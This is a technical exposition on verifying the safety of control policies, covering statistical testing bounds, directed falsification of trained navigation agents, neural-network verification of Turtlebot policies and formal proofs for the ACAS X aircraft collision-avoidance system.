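The certificate from the 27,000 runs says that if someone draws a plan for ten vehicles uniformly from the permitted starts and destinations, the probability that some vehicle fails to arrive within 4,000 time units is below 1 percent. The 99 percent again describes the testing procedure. (The zero-failure bound, which is tighter when no run fails, gives a limit of about 0.017 percent.)

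*Probabilistic verification of decentralized multi-agent control strategies*, by Pallottino, Bicchi and Frazzoli, explains that probabilistic verification evaluates the probability that a property holds. Yet it summarizes the result by calling the sparsity condition sufficient "to within an approximation of 1%". This wording is misleading, because a sufficient condition must work in every case, and the successful runs do not rule out exceptions.

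Runs with clustered destinations show how large the difference can be. Pallottino and colleagues ran more than 20,000 simulations outside the sparsity condition, and all vehicles arrived in 96.4 percent of them. Yet by their theorem, each of those sets of destinations has a start that leads to a livelock, so none of them guarantees arrival. The livelocks in the proof start from evenly spaced rings of vehicles, which a random draw is unlikely to produce but a human dispatcher might well choose.

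They then combined the two sets of runs into an overall success rate, for settings in which 95 percent of plans satisfy the condition:

$$0.99\times 0.95+0.96433\times 0.05.$$

They give the result as 99.8 percent, but the sum is 98.9 percent. Getting 99.8 percent requires replacing the certified 99 percent with the 100 percent they observed.

A certificate for a mixture can also hide a high failure rate in one part of it. The 50,000 runs covered nine different numbers of vehicles. If each number was equally common, plans with ten vehicles made up a ninth of the draws. Up to 6.75 percent of those plans could then fail without pushing the overall failure rate above 0.75 percent, if all the others succeeded.

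### Choosing from an infinite family

The roundabout simulations tested a single policy that its designers had fixed in advance. Choosing the policy with the best test results requires a correction for luck, as in Vincent and colleagues' example of a hundred identical policies. For a finite number of candidates, this correction is cheap. Suppose the designer draws $N$ random situations and uses the same ones for all $n$ candidates. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, show that if

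$$N\ge\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

then, with confidence $1-\delta$, every candidate that passes all $N$ tests has a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1 percent, one candidate takes 461 situations and a million candidates take only 1,843. The formula still fails for an infinite family.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a solution in statistical learning theory in 1971, and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar, Roberto Tempo and others later brought it into control theory. The designer needs uniform convergence, meaning that the largest gap between measured and true failure rates, over all policies in the family, shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows. An infinite family can have this property because $N$ tests produce at most $2^N$ different patterns of passes and failures, and often far fewer. The tests can't distinguish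 between policies with the same pattern, so only the number of patterns matters.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how rich these patterns can be. It is the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every possible pattern. Suppose a policy is a stopping distance, a situation is the distance to an obstacle, and the robot crashes if it needs at least that distance to stop. At any one obstacle distance, some policies pass and others fail. With two distances, such as 1 metre and 2 metres, no policy can pass at the shorter and fail at the longer, so the VC dimension is 1 even though the family is infinite.

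Other families have an infinite VC dimension, so a designer can learn little about them from tests. For example, a family could contain, for every finite list of situations the designer might test, a policy that passes all those tests and crashes in every other situation.

If the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, the number of patterns grows no faster than about $N^d$, and the correction works again. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities*, use a bound that, for policies with no failures in the tests, requires

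$$N\ge\frac{5}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta}+d\,\ln\frac{40}{\epsilon}\right).$$

They apply it to a controller that must limit the effect of disturbances on a robot arm joint. Six physical properties of the joint, such as its gearbox ratio and spring stiffness, may each differ from nominal by up to 15 percent. The design has 13 adjustable numbers, most of them auxiliary quantities in the mathematics, and its VC dimension is at most 269. For a failure probability of 1 percent and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of error, the formula gives about 1.13 million samples.

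The number is so high because the guarantee covers every design that passes, including those that nobody would pick. Chamanbaz and colleagues therefore also propose a method that needs fewer samples. It finds a candidate design with a small sample, checks it on fresh samples, and tries again with a larger sample if the candidate fails. At the same accuracy and confidence, this took on average about 1,280 samples to find the design and 2,690 to check it, but the guarantee covers only the final design.

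The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced, avoids the VC dimension if the problem is convex. This means, among other things, that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The designer draws $N$ situations and picks the best design that passes all of them. In a convex problem with $k$ parameters, at most $k$ of the sampled situations determine which design is best, so there is much less room for luck. Alamo and colleagues show that it is enough to draw

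$$N\ge\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+(k-1)+\sqrt{2(k-1)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

situations. With 13 parameters and the same accuracy and confidence as before, that is about 5,100 instead of 1.13 million. The robot arm problem is not convex, however, and neither is collision avoidance in general. At the crossing of A and B, "A first" and "B first" are both acceptable, but a blend of them can be a collision.

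All these results still only bound a probability. Uniform convergence allows a designer to say

$$\text{for every policy that passed:}\quad \Pr(\text{failure in a random situation})\le\epsilon.$$

This covers every policy that passed, but not every situation. Suppose all policies in a family crash in the same situations, which make up one in ten million. A sample of 1.13 million situations has an 89 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, every policy passes and the statement about probability is true, even though every policy can still crash.

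### When samples do amount to a proof

A bound on how fast the result changes can turn a grid of braking tests into a proof, and it also determines how fine the grid must be. Let the clearance be the smallest distance between the two robots' edges at any time during a run, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of some parameter. If a tested setting has a clearance above $m$, every setting within $m/L$ of it has a positive clearance. On a grid with spacing $2m/L$, every setting is within $m/L$ of a grid point, as long as the first and last grid points are within $m/L$ of the ends of the interval. If every grid point has a clearance above $m$, the whole interval is free of collisions.

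In the crossing example, the clearance changes by at most $3.54k$ metres per unit of $\theta$, where $k$ is the steepness of the curve. In the piece of the policy set where A arrives at least one second before B, the clearance is always above 0.2 metres. With $k=1$, eight tests spaced 0.113 apart in $\theta$ prove that this piece is safe, but with $k$ at a million, the same proof takes about 8.8 million tests.

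The samples can even be random, as long as the tester checks the gaps between them afterwards. Random sampling is wasteful, however, because the largest gap between a million random points on an interval is typically about 14 times the spacing of a regular grid with the same number of points.

Calliess, Osborne and Roberts (2014), in *Conservative Collision Prediction and Avoidance for Stochastic Trajectories*, use such a bound along the time axis. Planners often check for collisions only at fixed moments and can miss one in between. If a safety margin $f$ changes by at most $L$ per second, its value between two checks at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ cannot fall below

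$$\frac{f(t_1)+f(t_2)}{2}-\frac{L(t_2-t_1)}{2}.$$

If both checks give $m$, this floor stays at or above zero as long as the checks are at most $2m/L$ apart, which is the grid spacing given above. For two robots that each drive at up to 1 metre per second, the clearance changes by at most 2 metres per second, so a clearance of 0.2 metres at each check allows a check every 0.2 seconds. The algorithm places each new check where the floor is lowest, rather than on a fixed grid, and stops when it finds a negative margin or when the floor is nowhere negative. It therefore needs few checks for periods when the robots are far apart.

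The robots' motion is partly random in this work. The margin at each moment is the distance between their expected positions, minus their size and an allowance for uncertainty calculated from only means and variances. A positive margin guarantees that the probability of a collision at that moment is below a chosen limit. Calliess and colleagues accept false alarms so that they never miss a moment when the probability exceeds the limit. However, the limit applies to each moment separately, so the probability of a collision at some point during the encounter can exceed it.

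Time is a single dimension, so it takes few checks to cover. A set of policies usually has more parameters, and the grid has to cover all of them. With 100 points per axis, two parameters take 10,000 tests and ten parameters take $10^{20}$, which would last about three million years at a million simulations per second. Under the formula for finite families, about 5,100 random situations are enough to bound the failure probability of any policy on the same grid at 1 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The statistical claim takes far fewer tests because it allows for rare failures.

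Cheng and Kumar's *Sampling-based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems* applies the covering idea to a search for disturbances that drive a system into an unsafe state. The algorithm starts from a grid of initial states, tries a grid of inputs at each time step, and simulates the resulting trajectories up to a fixed time limit. It raises an alarm when a trajectory is unsafe or its safety margin falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$. If the grids are fine enough, every unsafe trajectory has a simulated neighbour that triggers the alarm, so a search without an alarm proves that the system is safe up to the time limit. If the only alarms come from safe trajectories with margins below $\epsilon$, the search is inconclusive, and the designer has to repeat it with a smaller tolerance and a finer grid. The input can also be the steering of a second robot, in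 which case the proof covers every policy that produces steering of the permitted form.

"Fine enough" depends on how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. The permitted gap between sampled states shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{L_x\Delta t}-1}{e^{L_x\Delta t(K+1)}-1},$$

where $L_x$ limits how fast the system's motion changes with its state and $K$ is the number of time steps of length $\Delta t$. With $L_x$ at 1 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, a ten-second guarantee needs a grid about 150 times finer than a five-second one, along every axis. Two unicycle robots have six state coordinates between them, so the number of grid cells grows more than ten-trillion-fold. Cheng and Kumar describe their conditions as sufficient but conservative, so a coarser grid may be enough in practice, but their theorem does not cover it.

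A grid would not have settled the roundabout conjecture either. The starts and destinations of ten vehicles have 60 coordinates in total, so testing 100 points along each would require $10^{120}$ simulations. There is also no known $L$ for the arrival time. The vehicles switch between modes, so a tiny shift in one starting position can change which disc rolls around which, and that can change the rest of the run.

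## Trained navigation agents whose rare failures random tests missed

When a space of tests is too large to cover with a grid, a tester can still use falsification, a directed search for a counterexample. The search needs some guide to which tests are likely to fail. At the crossing of A and B, the guide was the order in which the robots went through. With agents trained by trial and error, the tester often has no such guide and sees only whether each run ended in a crash. If crashes are rare, almost all runs look the same.

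In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a racing car. Each test used a new track, whose shape depended on 12 random numbers, and a run failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random pose, and a run failed if the humanoid fell. The humanoid does not navigate, but it was the harder test for the method because it failed far less often than the car.

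### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

After training, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, and the training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs. The researchers would have needed far more runs than that to learn which poses are dangerous from the trained agent's falls alone. They used failures from training instead, because an agent fails much more often while it is still learning, and often from starting conditions similar to those that make the trained agent fail. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

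To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. Predicting the risk of a track or pose takes far less time than simulating a run. The table gives the median expected number of runs until the first failure across five agents of each kind, with the range in brackets.

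| Agent | Random tests | Directed tests | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The directed search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a 95 percent chance of seeing even one fall, random testing would have needed more runs than the training used.

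A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this often found failures much faster than random testing, but one of the five agents didn't repeat any of its old failures. It had learned to handle those starting poses but still had other weaknesses. Rerunning the old tracks revealed no crashes by the driving agents either.

Even a perfect predictor cannot speed up the search by more than a factor of $n$, the number of random candidates it chooses from, because the chance that $n$ candidates include a failing one is at most $n$ times the chance for a single candidate. At the crossing with a steepness of one million, the colliding settings make up 1.42 in 10 million. A perfect predictor with 10,000 candidates per run would find one after about 700 runs on average, instead of 7 million. The predictor would not help with the braking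 dials that collide only when both are at the end stop, because no random candidate will be that pair.

### Estimating a failure rate from deliberately hard tests

An agent that falls after 33 directed tests does not have a failure rate of one in 33, because the tester picked hard poses on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of a starting condition $x$ in normal use and $q(x)$ its density in the tests, and let $c_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate after $N$ runs is

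$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose that 1 percent of poses are hard, and that the agent falls in one of every hundred runs from a hard pose but never from any other. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests contain one fall on average. If the tester starts half of the runs from hard poses, those poses are 50 times as common as normal, so each fall is counted as one fiftieth of a fall. The 10,000 tests now contain about 50 falls, which together count as one. The estimated failure rate is still one in 10,000, but it depends much less on chance.

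Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most accurate when $q$ is proportional to $p$ times the square root of the true failure probability, and they use the predictor's output in place of that probability. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving agent. These gains are much smaller than those of the search, because the search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes noticeably to the rate.

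The estimates also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent, taken from different points in its training. Random tests had found no failures in 36 of them by the end of the evaluation, so the tests could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers found a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have chosen. The failure rate did not fall steadily as training went on, so the latest version was not a safe default.

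### How the predictor can miss a failure

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished one. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product,

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ measures how hard the starting condition is and $h$ how weak the agent is. The many failures of weak agents then reveal $g$. It hardly matters if the predictor gets $h$ wrong for the finished agent, since this does not change which starting conditions rank highest.

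But training can also create new failures. For example, a driving agent might learn to cut corners only late in training, and then clip a wall that its slower predecessors never came near. The predictor would give such tracks a low score, so the search would rarely or never try them. The estimated failure rate would still be correct on average, as long as every track on which the agent can crash keeps some chance of selection. However, if the tester draws these tracks a thousand times less often than normal, a crash on one of them counts a thousand times as much. The sample will probably contain no such crash, and the reported rate will then be too low.

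Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, and that running random tests alongside the directed ones at worst doubles the amount of testing. They also checked their estimates against 5 million random runs of the driving agent and 20 million of the humanoid. That check is reassuring for these agents, but it isn't possible when failures are too rare for random runs to find.

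### Why no order of tests suits every robot

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-Based Safety Testing*, prove that a tester needs some assumption about the robot to gain anything from directed search. Their theorem compares testers who use the same finite pool of scenarios and never repeat one, but who go through the pool in different orders or with different probabilities. The testers know nothing about the robot, in the strong sense that every conceivable rule for how it moves from one state to the next is equally likely. For any two such testers $T_1$ and $T_2$, and any sequence of results $g$ from $m$ runs,

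$$\sum_f P(g\mid f,m,T_1)=\sum_f P(g\mid f,m,T_2),$$

where the sum runs over all conceivable systems $f$. Averaged over all of them, a tester who favours high-risk scenarios finds failures no sooner than one who picks at random.

Suppose a robot either passes or crashes in each of four scenarios, so there are 16 possible robots. Eight of them crash in whichever scenario the tester tries first. If the robot passes, eight possibilities remain, and four of those crash in the next scenario. After three passes, two possible robots remain, and one of them crashes in the last scenario. The three passes therefore provide no information about the fourth scenario, regardless of the order of the tests.

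The theorem is compatible with the speed-ups for the humanoid and the racing car, because the predictor was trained on thousands of runs by earlier versions of the same agent. Weng and colleagues argue that the gains reported for directed search in general are not counterexamples, because the tested systems were never complete black boxes. They also concede that total ignorance is impossible to assume in their own driving example, since a car cannot accelerate arbitrarily or slide sideways. Directed search can therefore still be useful in practice, but the theorem implies that its advantage comes from knowledge about a particular kind of robot and can disappear when the robot changes.

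Their simulated experiments with Cassie, a two-legged robot, illustrate this. They tested two walking controllers by pushing the robot from different directions. One controller was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left and the other to pushes from a different direction, so a test plan that quickly finds falls with one controller is slow with the other. The strength of the push did not reliably predict a fall either. In one case, a controller withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after one of 10.

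In a second experiment, a car followed a lead vehicle that used one of five driving styles to try to provoke a collision. Over 1,000 random starts, a style learned by optimization caused the most collisions, but testing with it alone would have missed some that a simpler scripted style caused. In one of these, the lead vehicle started 10 metres ahead in the next lane, moving 15 metres per second faster. With the learned style, it cut in and braked so early that the car behind could stop, while with the scripted style it waited longer and caused a crash.

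Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, argue that an operator cannot learn where the robot is safe from a list of failures or a failure rate. They look for a region of states that the robot almost never leaves and in which no failure occurs. Confirming such a region with a tolerance of 1 percent and a one-in-10,000 chance of error takes 917 clean runs, as the exact zero-failure bound gives. They consider absolute safety of little practical value for data-based methods, because real evaluations only require a sufficiently low risk. As with the braking dials, whether this is reasonable depends on how closely the tests resemble actual use.

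### Generating failures and training on them

A predictor that picks from random candidates can only find failures among them. Newer methods train a model to generate failing tests directly. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, simulate a car crossing an intersection while another vehicle approaches from one of four directions. The car measures the other vehicle's position and velocity 23 times, with a random error each time. A diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, learns to turn random numbers into sequences of sensor errors that make the car crash. Its training can use the smallest distance between the vehicles in each run, which is more informative than whether they crashed.

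The researchers first ran about 800 million random simulations over three weeks and found 5,020 collisions, or about one in 160,000. Between 0.5 and 21 percent of the error sequences from the diffusion models led to a collision, depending on the direction of the other vehicle. The size of the gain is uncertain because a separate batch of 130,000 random runs, described as using the same controller configuration, had a collision rate about 35 times higher than the 800 million, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

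A generator can also produce many failures of only a few kinds. An early model for all four directions learned mostly from collisions with vehicles from the north, the most frequent kind, and overlooked the others. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one model per direction. They also built faster versions that generate an error sequence in one step instead of 1,000. For vehicles from the north, the faster version raised the share of sequences that cause a collision from 0.5 to 2.3 percent, but its coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. Coverage is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the variety of known failures the samples capture. The known failures come from the random simulations, so missing a kind of collision that random testing also missed does not lower the score.

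The researchers then used the generated failures to make the car safer. At each step, a new planner generates possible collisions and looks for the route that stays farthest from them. It still crashed 11 times in 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for the original controller.

Designers can also use hard cases to change the training itself. Standard training maximizes average performance over a distribution of starting conditions, so an agent can score well while failing in rare conditions that it could have handled. But if the agent trains only on the worst case, and that case is a snowstorm in which no driver could avoid a crash, every policy does equally badly and the agent learns nothing. A designer has to exclude such inevitable collision states from the permitted starts, though the designer often does not know which they are.

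In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate the set of survivable conditions while they train the agent. In a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, whereas a crash may only mean that the agent is not good enough yet. Their method therefore gives safe runs more weight. It divides training between ordinary conditions, conditions that no run has yet survived, and conditions that the agent once handled but now handles badly. On difficult starting conditions in simulated control tasks, the resulting policies covered over 50 percent more than those of the best earlier method. Because the method finds its worst cases by sampling, it does not prove that the trained policy is safe in all survivable conditions.

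### Checking the network instead of running it

Neural-network verification can prove that a trained policy never chooses a certain action within a given range of inputs. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, applied it to 780 policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. The robot measures the distance to obstacles with seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart, and knows the direction and distance of its target. At each step it moves 5 centimetres forward or turns 30 degrees left or right on the spot. The researchers trained the policies with three learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept only those that reached the target in at least 96 percent of training runs.

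The verifier receives a network, a range for each input and a description of the unwanted output. It either finds an input in that range that produces the unwanted output or proves that none exists. This is possible because each hidden neuron in these networks outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. For any fixed choice of which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods for linear inequalities can determine whether such an input exists. The 32 hidden neurons allow at most $2^{32}$ such choices, about 4.3 billion, and the verifier can rule out many of them at once.

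Amir and colleagues checked six properties. In the three collision properties, an obstacle is 13.5 to 18.5 centimetres away along one beam, there is at least 20 centimetres of free space along each of the other six, and the unwanted output is to drive forward. The three loop properties concern a robot with room to move that turns on the spot forever.

| Unwanted behaviour | Policies that can show it |
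|---|---|
| Drives forward with an obstacle straight ahead | 699 of 780 |
| Drives forward with an obstacle 30 degrees to the left | 710 of 780 |
| Drives forward with an obstacle 30 degrees to the right | 717 of 780 |
| Alternates between right and left turns | 619 of 779 |
| Turns left in a full circle, 12 times in a row | 87 of 547 |
| Turns right in a full circle, 12 times in a row | 206 of 562 |

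The totals differ because the verifier did not settle every query. Most collision queries took seconds, but checking for a full circle involves running the network 12 times in a row, and many of those queries reached the 12-hour limit. At least one collision property was violated by 752 policies, and at least one of the six properties by 778. Both remaining policies were trained with PPO. One drove forward only when an obstacle was at least about 88 centimetres away, compared with 42 for the other.

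A violation means that some sensor reading leads to the wrong action, though the robot may rarely encounter that reading. The researchers also ran flawed policies on a physical Turtlebot and report that the policies behaved as predicted, but they summarize the trials in a video rather than giving failure counts.

Passing these checks does not rule out a collision. To compare the algorithms fairly, the researchers counted a collision violation only if the score for driving forward exceeded the others by a set margin, which was larger than the margin in 75 percent of sampled decisions. But the robot drives forward whenever that score is highest, so a policy that passed may still hit an obstacle when the scores are close. The properties also cover only what the beams detect. At a distance of 18.5 centimetres, neighbouring beams are almost 10 centimetres apart, so a chair leg can stand between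 them.

The study also compared verification with a gradient attack, a common form of falsification for neural networks. The attack starts from an input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score of the unwanted action. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found, or about two thirds. It found 88 percent of them for Reinforce policies but only 53 percent for DDQN policies. Each attack used a single starting point and 40 steps, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap.

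### A verified list is not a verified set

Each of these queries covers infinitely many sensor readings but only one policy. A network of this size has 483 adjustable numbers, and every combination of values is a different policy. Checking 780 of them proves nothing about the rest, not even about a policy halfway between two that passed. This doesn't matter if the manufacturer installs one verified policy and never changes it, but if the robot keeps learning after delivery, its first update produces an unchecked policy.

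Further training can also remove a property a policy already had. Amir and colleagues saved each policy at five stages of training and looked for cases where it avoided full circles at one stage but not at a later one. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO.

Verification can cover an infinite set if the policies differ only in a setting that the network receives as an input. For example, the position of a customer's dial could be a tenth input, and a single query could cover its whole range. This is harder when the weights vary, because the second layer then multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron outputs, and fixing which neurons output zero no longer leaves a linear formula. A proof for such a set is easier to build on something that all its policies share, such as a limit on the actions they may take.

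## Aircraft collision avoidance, where proof covers pilots who choose freely

An instruction to a pilot can be a limit of this kind. "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" permits infinitely many climbs, and a proof about the instruction covers all of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS X), which gives such instructions. It is the successor to TCAS, which dates to the 1970s.

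ACAS X tracks the positions and velocities of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to change or keep the vertical speed, but never to turn. It has 16 such instructions, called advisories, which range from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more". A further message, "clear of conflict", means that the pilot need not do anything. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. (A foot is about 30 centimetres.)

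Pilots vary in how quickly and strongly they respond to an advisory. The designers assume that a pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of $g$ or more, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If ACAS X strengthens an earlier advisory, they assume a response within three seconds and an acceleration of at least a third of $g$. Within these limits, the pilot may fly any vertical path that complies with the advisory.

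### A table with half a trillion cases

ACAS X chooses advisories using a large table of scores that its designers calculated in advance. They gave a near collision a large penalty and each advisory a small one, because pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. For each stored state of an encounter, the table lists the expected total penalty for every possible advisory. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored states and, apart from some additional rules, issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. This method works well on average but doesn't guarantee that every advisory is safe.

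Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) report in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. They consider direct verification infeasible. A direct proof would have to follow the aircraft as they move continuously through these regions while the advisory and the pilot's response keep changing. Other engineers had simulated large numbers of encounters, some from recorded flights, but these simulations cover only finitely many encounters.

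In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first proved, without using the table, in which situations each advisory is safe. They then checked whether the table issues each advisory only in those situations.

### The safe region of an advisory

In one of the encounters they examined, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. A second aircraft, called the intruder, is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher. It approaches head-on at a relative speed of 200 feet per second while descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal distance is below 500 feet only between 17.5 and 22.5 seconds from now, so the vertical distance matters only during those five seconds.

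Suppose the pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second, and responds at once. The aircraft follows the lowest permitted path if the pilot immediately eases off to exactly 25 feet per second. After 17.5 seconds, the aircraft is 437.5 feet above its starting altitude, and the intruder has come down to 162.5 feet above that same altitude. They are 275 feet apart vertically, and the gap grows by 50 feet every second. Any other permitted response puts the aircraft higher, and therefore further from the intruder, so this one calculation covers infinitely many responses.

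In general, let $r$ be the horizontal distance now and $r_v$ the closing speed. Let $z(t)$ be the lowest altitude that the pilot can have at time $t$ while obeying a climb advisory, and $y(t)$ the intruder's altitude. The advisory is safe if

$$\forall t\ge 0:\quad |r-r_v t|>500\quad\text{or}\quad z(t)-y(t)>100.$$

The safe region is the set of relative positions and speeds for which this holds. If the aircraft is climbing at a rate $v$ below the required rate $v_{lo}$, and the pilot responds at once with at least the acceleration $a$, the lowest path is

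$$z(t)=\begin{cases} vt+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{for } t<(v_{lo}-v)/a,\\[2pt] v_{lo}t-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

For advisories that set an upper limit on the climb rate, the same argument uses the highest permitted path instead.

A delayed response makes the safe region smaller, because the pilot may do anything during the delay, including accelerate the wrong way. In the example, if the pilot takes five seconds to respond and may accelerate downwards at up to a sixth of $g$ during that time, the lowest path is still 226 feet above the intruder when the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. If the limit is half of $g$, the advisory is no longer safe, because the lowest path is 212 feet below the intruder at that moment and climbs through the intruder's altitude about four seconds later.

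Jeannin and colleagues proved their conditions with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover based on differential dynamic logic. If every advisory passes the test, no near collision occurs, regardless of how many advisories follow one another or how the pilot responds within the limits. They also showed that the same mathematics covers aircraft that approach at an angle. But the proof assumes that neither aircraft changes its horizontal velocity and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed.

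### Comparing the safe regions with the table

In the encounter above, the table's advisory was "do not climb". Without any advisory, the aircraft would have been 415 feet above the intruder when the horizontal distance fell below 500 feet. A pilot who levels off at once, at a quarter of $g$, climbs only another 68 feet. The intruder is 95 feet above the aircraft at 17.5 seconds and passes through its altitude a few seconds later. The advisory therefore causes a near collision unless a later one corrects it. An advisory fails the test if any response it permits is unsafe, so this one fails even though it also permits a descent fast enough to pass safely below the intruder.

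The proof confirmed a fault that the ACAS X team had already found independently by simulation and was correcting in a later version.

To check the whole table, Jeannin and colleagues needed a test without "for all $t$", so they replaced the condition with a short list of inequalities and proved the two equivalent. They then tested the advisory in each of the 648 billion stored states, under 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot. This took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and some other advisory passed.

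The first comparison covered about 196 billion states in which no earlier advisory was in force, and produced about 15 billion counterexamples. The designers considered these false alarms, because ACAS X is designed to start with a mild advisory and issue a stronger one later if necessary. The full system resolved many of the encounters that the researchers built from these states.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. For a climb advisory, their test takes the lowest point the pilot can reach before a second advisory takes effect and checks whether the strongest climb from there is safe forever. It also checks whether the strongest descent from the highest point is safe forever. The first advisory passes if either maneuver is safe and there is no near collision before the second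 advisory takes effect.

This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions. In one of them, two aircraft 1,500 feet apart are both descending, and the table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The aircraft receiving the advisory is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest descent advisory is for only 2,500, which is not enough to get clear of the intruder. An immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

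These counts are hard to interpret as a measure of danger. When the researchers assumed almost no stray acceleration and raised the pilot's delay from zero to five seconds, the number of counterexamples fell from 266 million to 32 million. That drop doesn't mean the table is safer with slower pilots, because states in which no advisory passes the test don't count as counterexamples, and the number of those states rose from 11.0 to 11.6 billion. The test is also cautious, so an advisory that fails it may still be safe. The 899 million counterexamples are 0.14 percent of the table, but they could make up a much larger or smaller share of real encounters, because the stored states are not weighted by how often aircraft get into them.

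The 648 billion checks do not verify the table, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored states and the checks give no guarantee for the values in between. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. As with the grid of braking tests, a proof would need a limit on how much can change from one point to the next. The comparison also assumes that ACAS X knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft.

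### Two pilots who decide independently

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious restriction. In the example, a pilot who climbs at exactly 25 feet per second reaches 500 feet after 20 seconds, just as the aircraft meet horizontally. If the intruder levels off at 500 feet instead of continuing its descent, they collide. Jeannin and colleagues note that aircraft at high vertical rates may in some cases be more likely to level off than to continue.

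Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a hybrid game, which combines the separate decisions of two players with continuous motion. One player is the pilot who receives the advisory, and the other is the intruder. The intruder's pilot does not want a collision either, but may make it more likely by mistake, so the proof has to cover the worst case. It must supply a winning strategy for the first pilot:

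$$\forall\,\text{safe advisories}\quad \exists\, a_o\quad \forall\, a_i\in[-c,c]:\quad\text{no near collision}.$$

Here $a_o$ is the pilot's vertical acceleration, $a_i$ is the intruder's, and $c$ is the intruder's maximum. The intruder may change $a_i$ any number of times before the pilot can react, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

The winning strategy is to add $c$, the intruder's maximum acceleration, to the acceleration $a$ that would be enough against an intruder that flies straight. The pilot accelerates at $a+c$ until the climb rate relative to the intruder reaches its target, and at $c$ from then on. Whatever the intruder does, the relative acceleration is at least $a$ at first and never negative later, so the safe region from the earlier proof still applies as long as all speeds are relative to the intruder. The aircraft must be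 able to accelerate at $a+c$. If $a$ is a quarter of $g$ and the aircraft can accelerate at half of $g$, the proof covers intruders that accelerate at up to a quarter of $g$. Cleaveland and colleagues concede that no such guarantee is possible against an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

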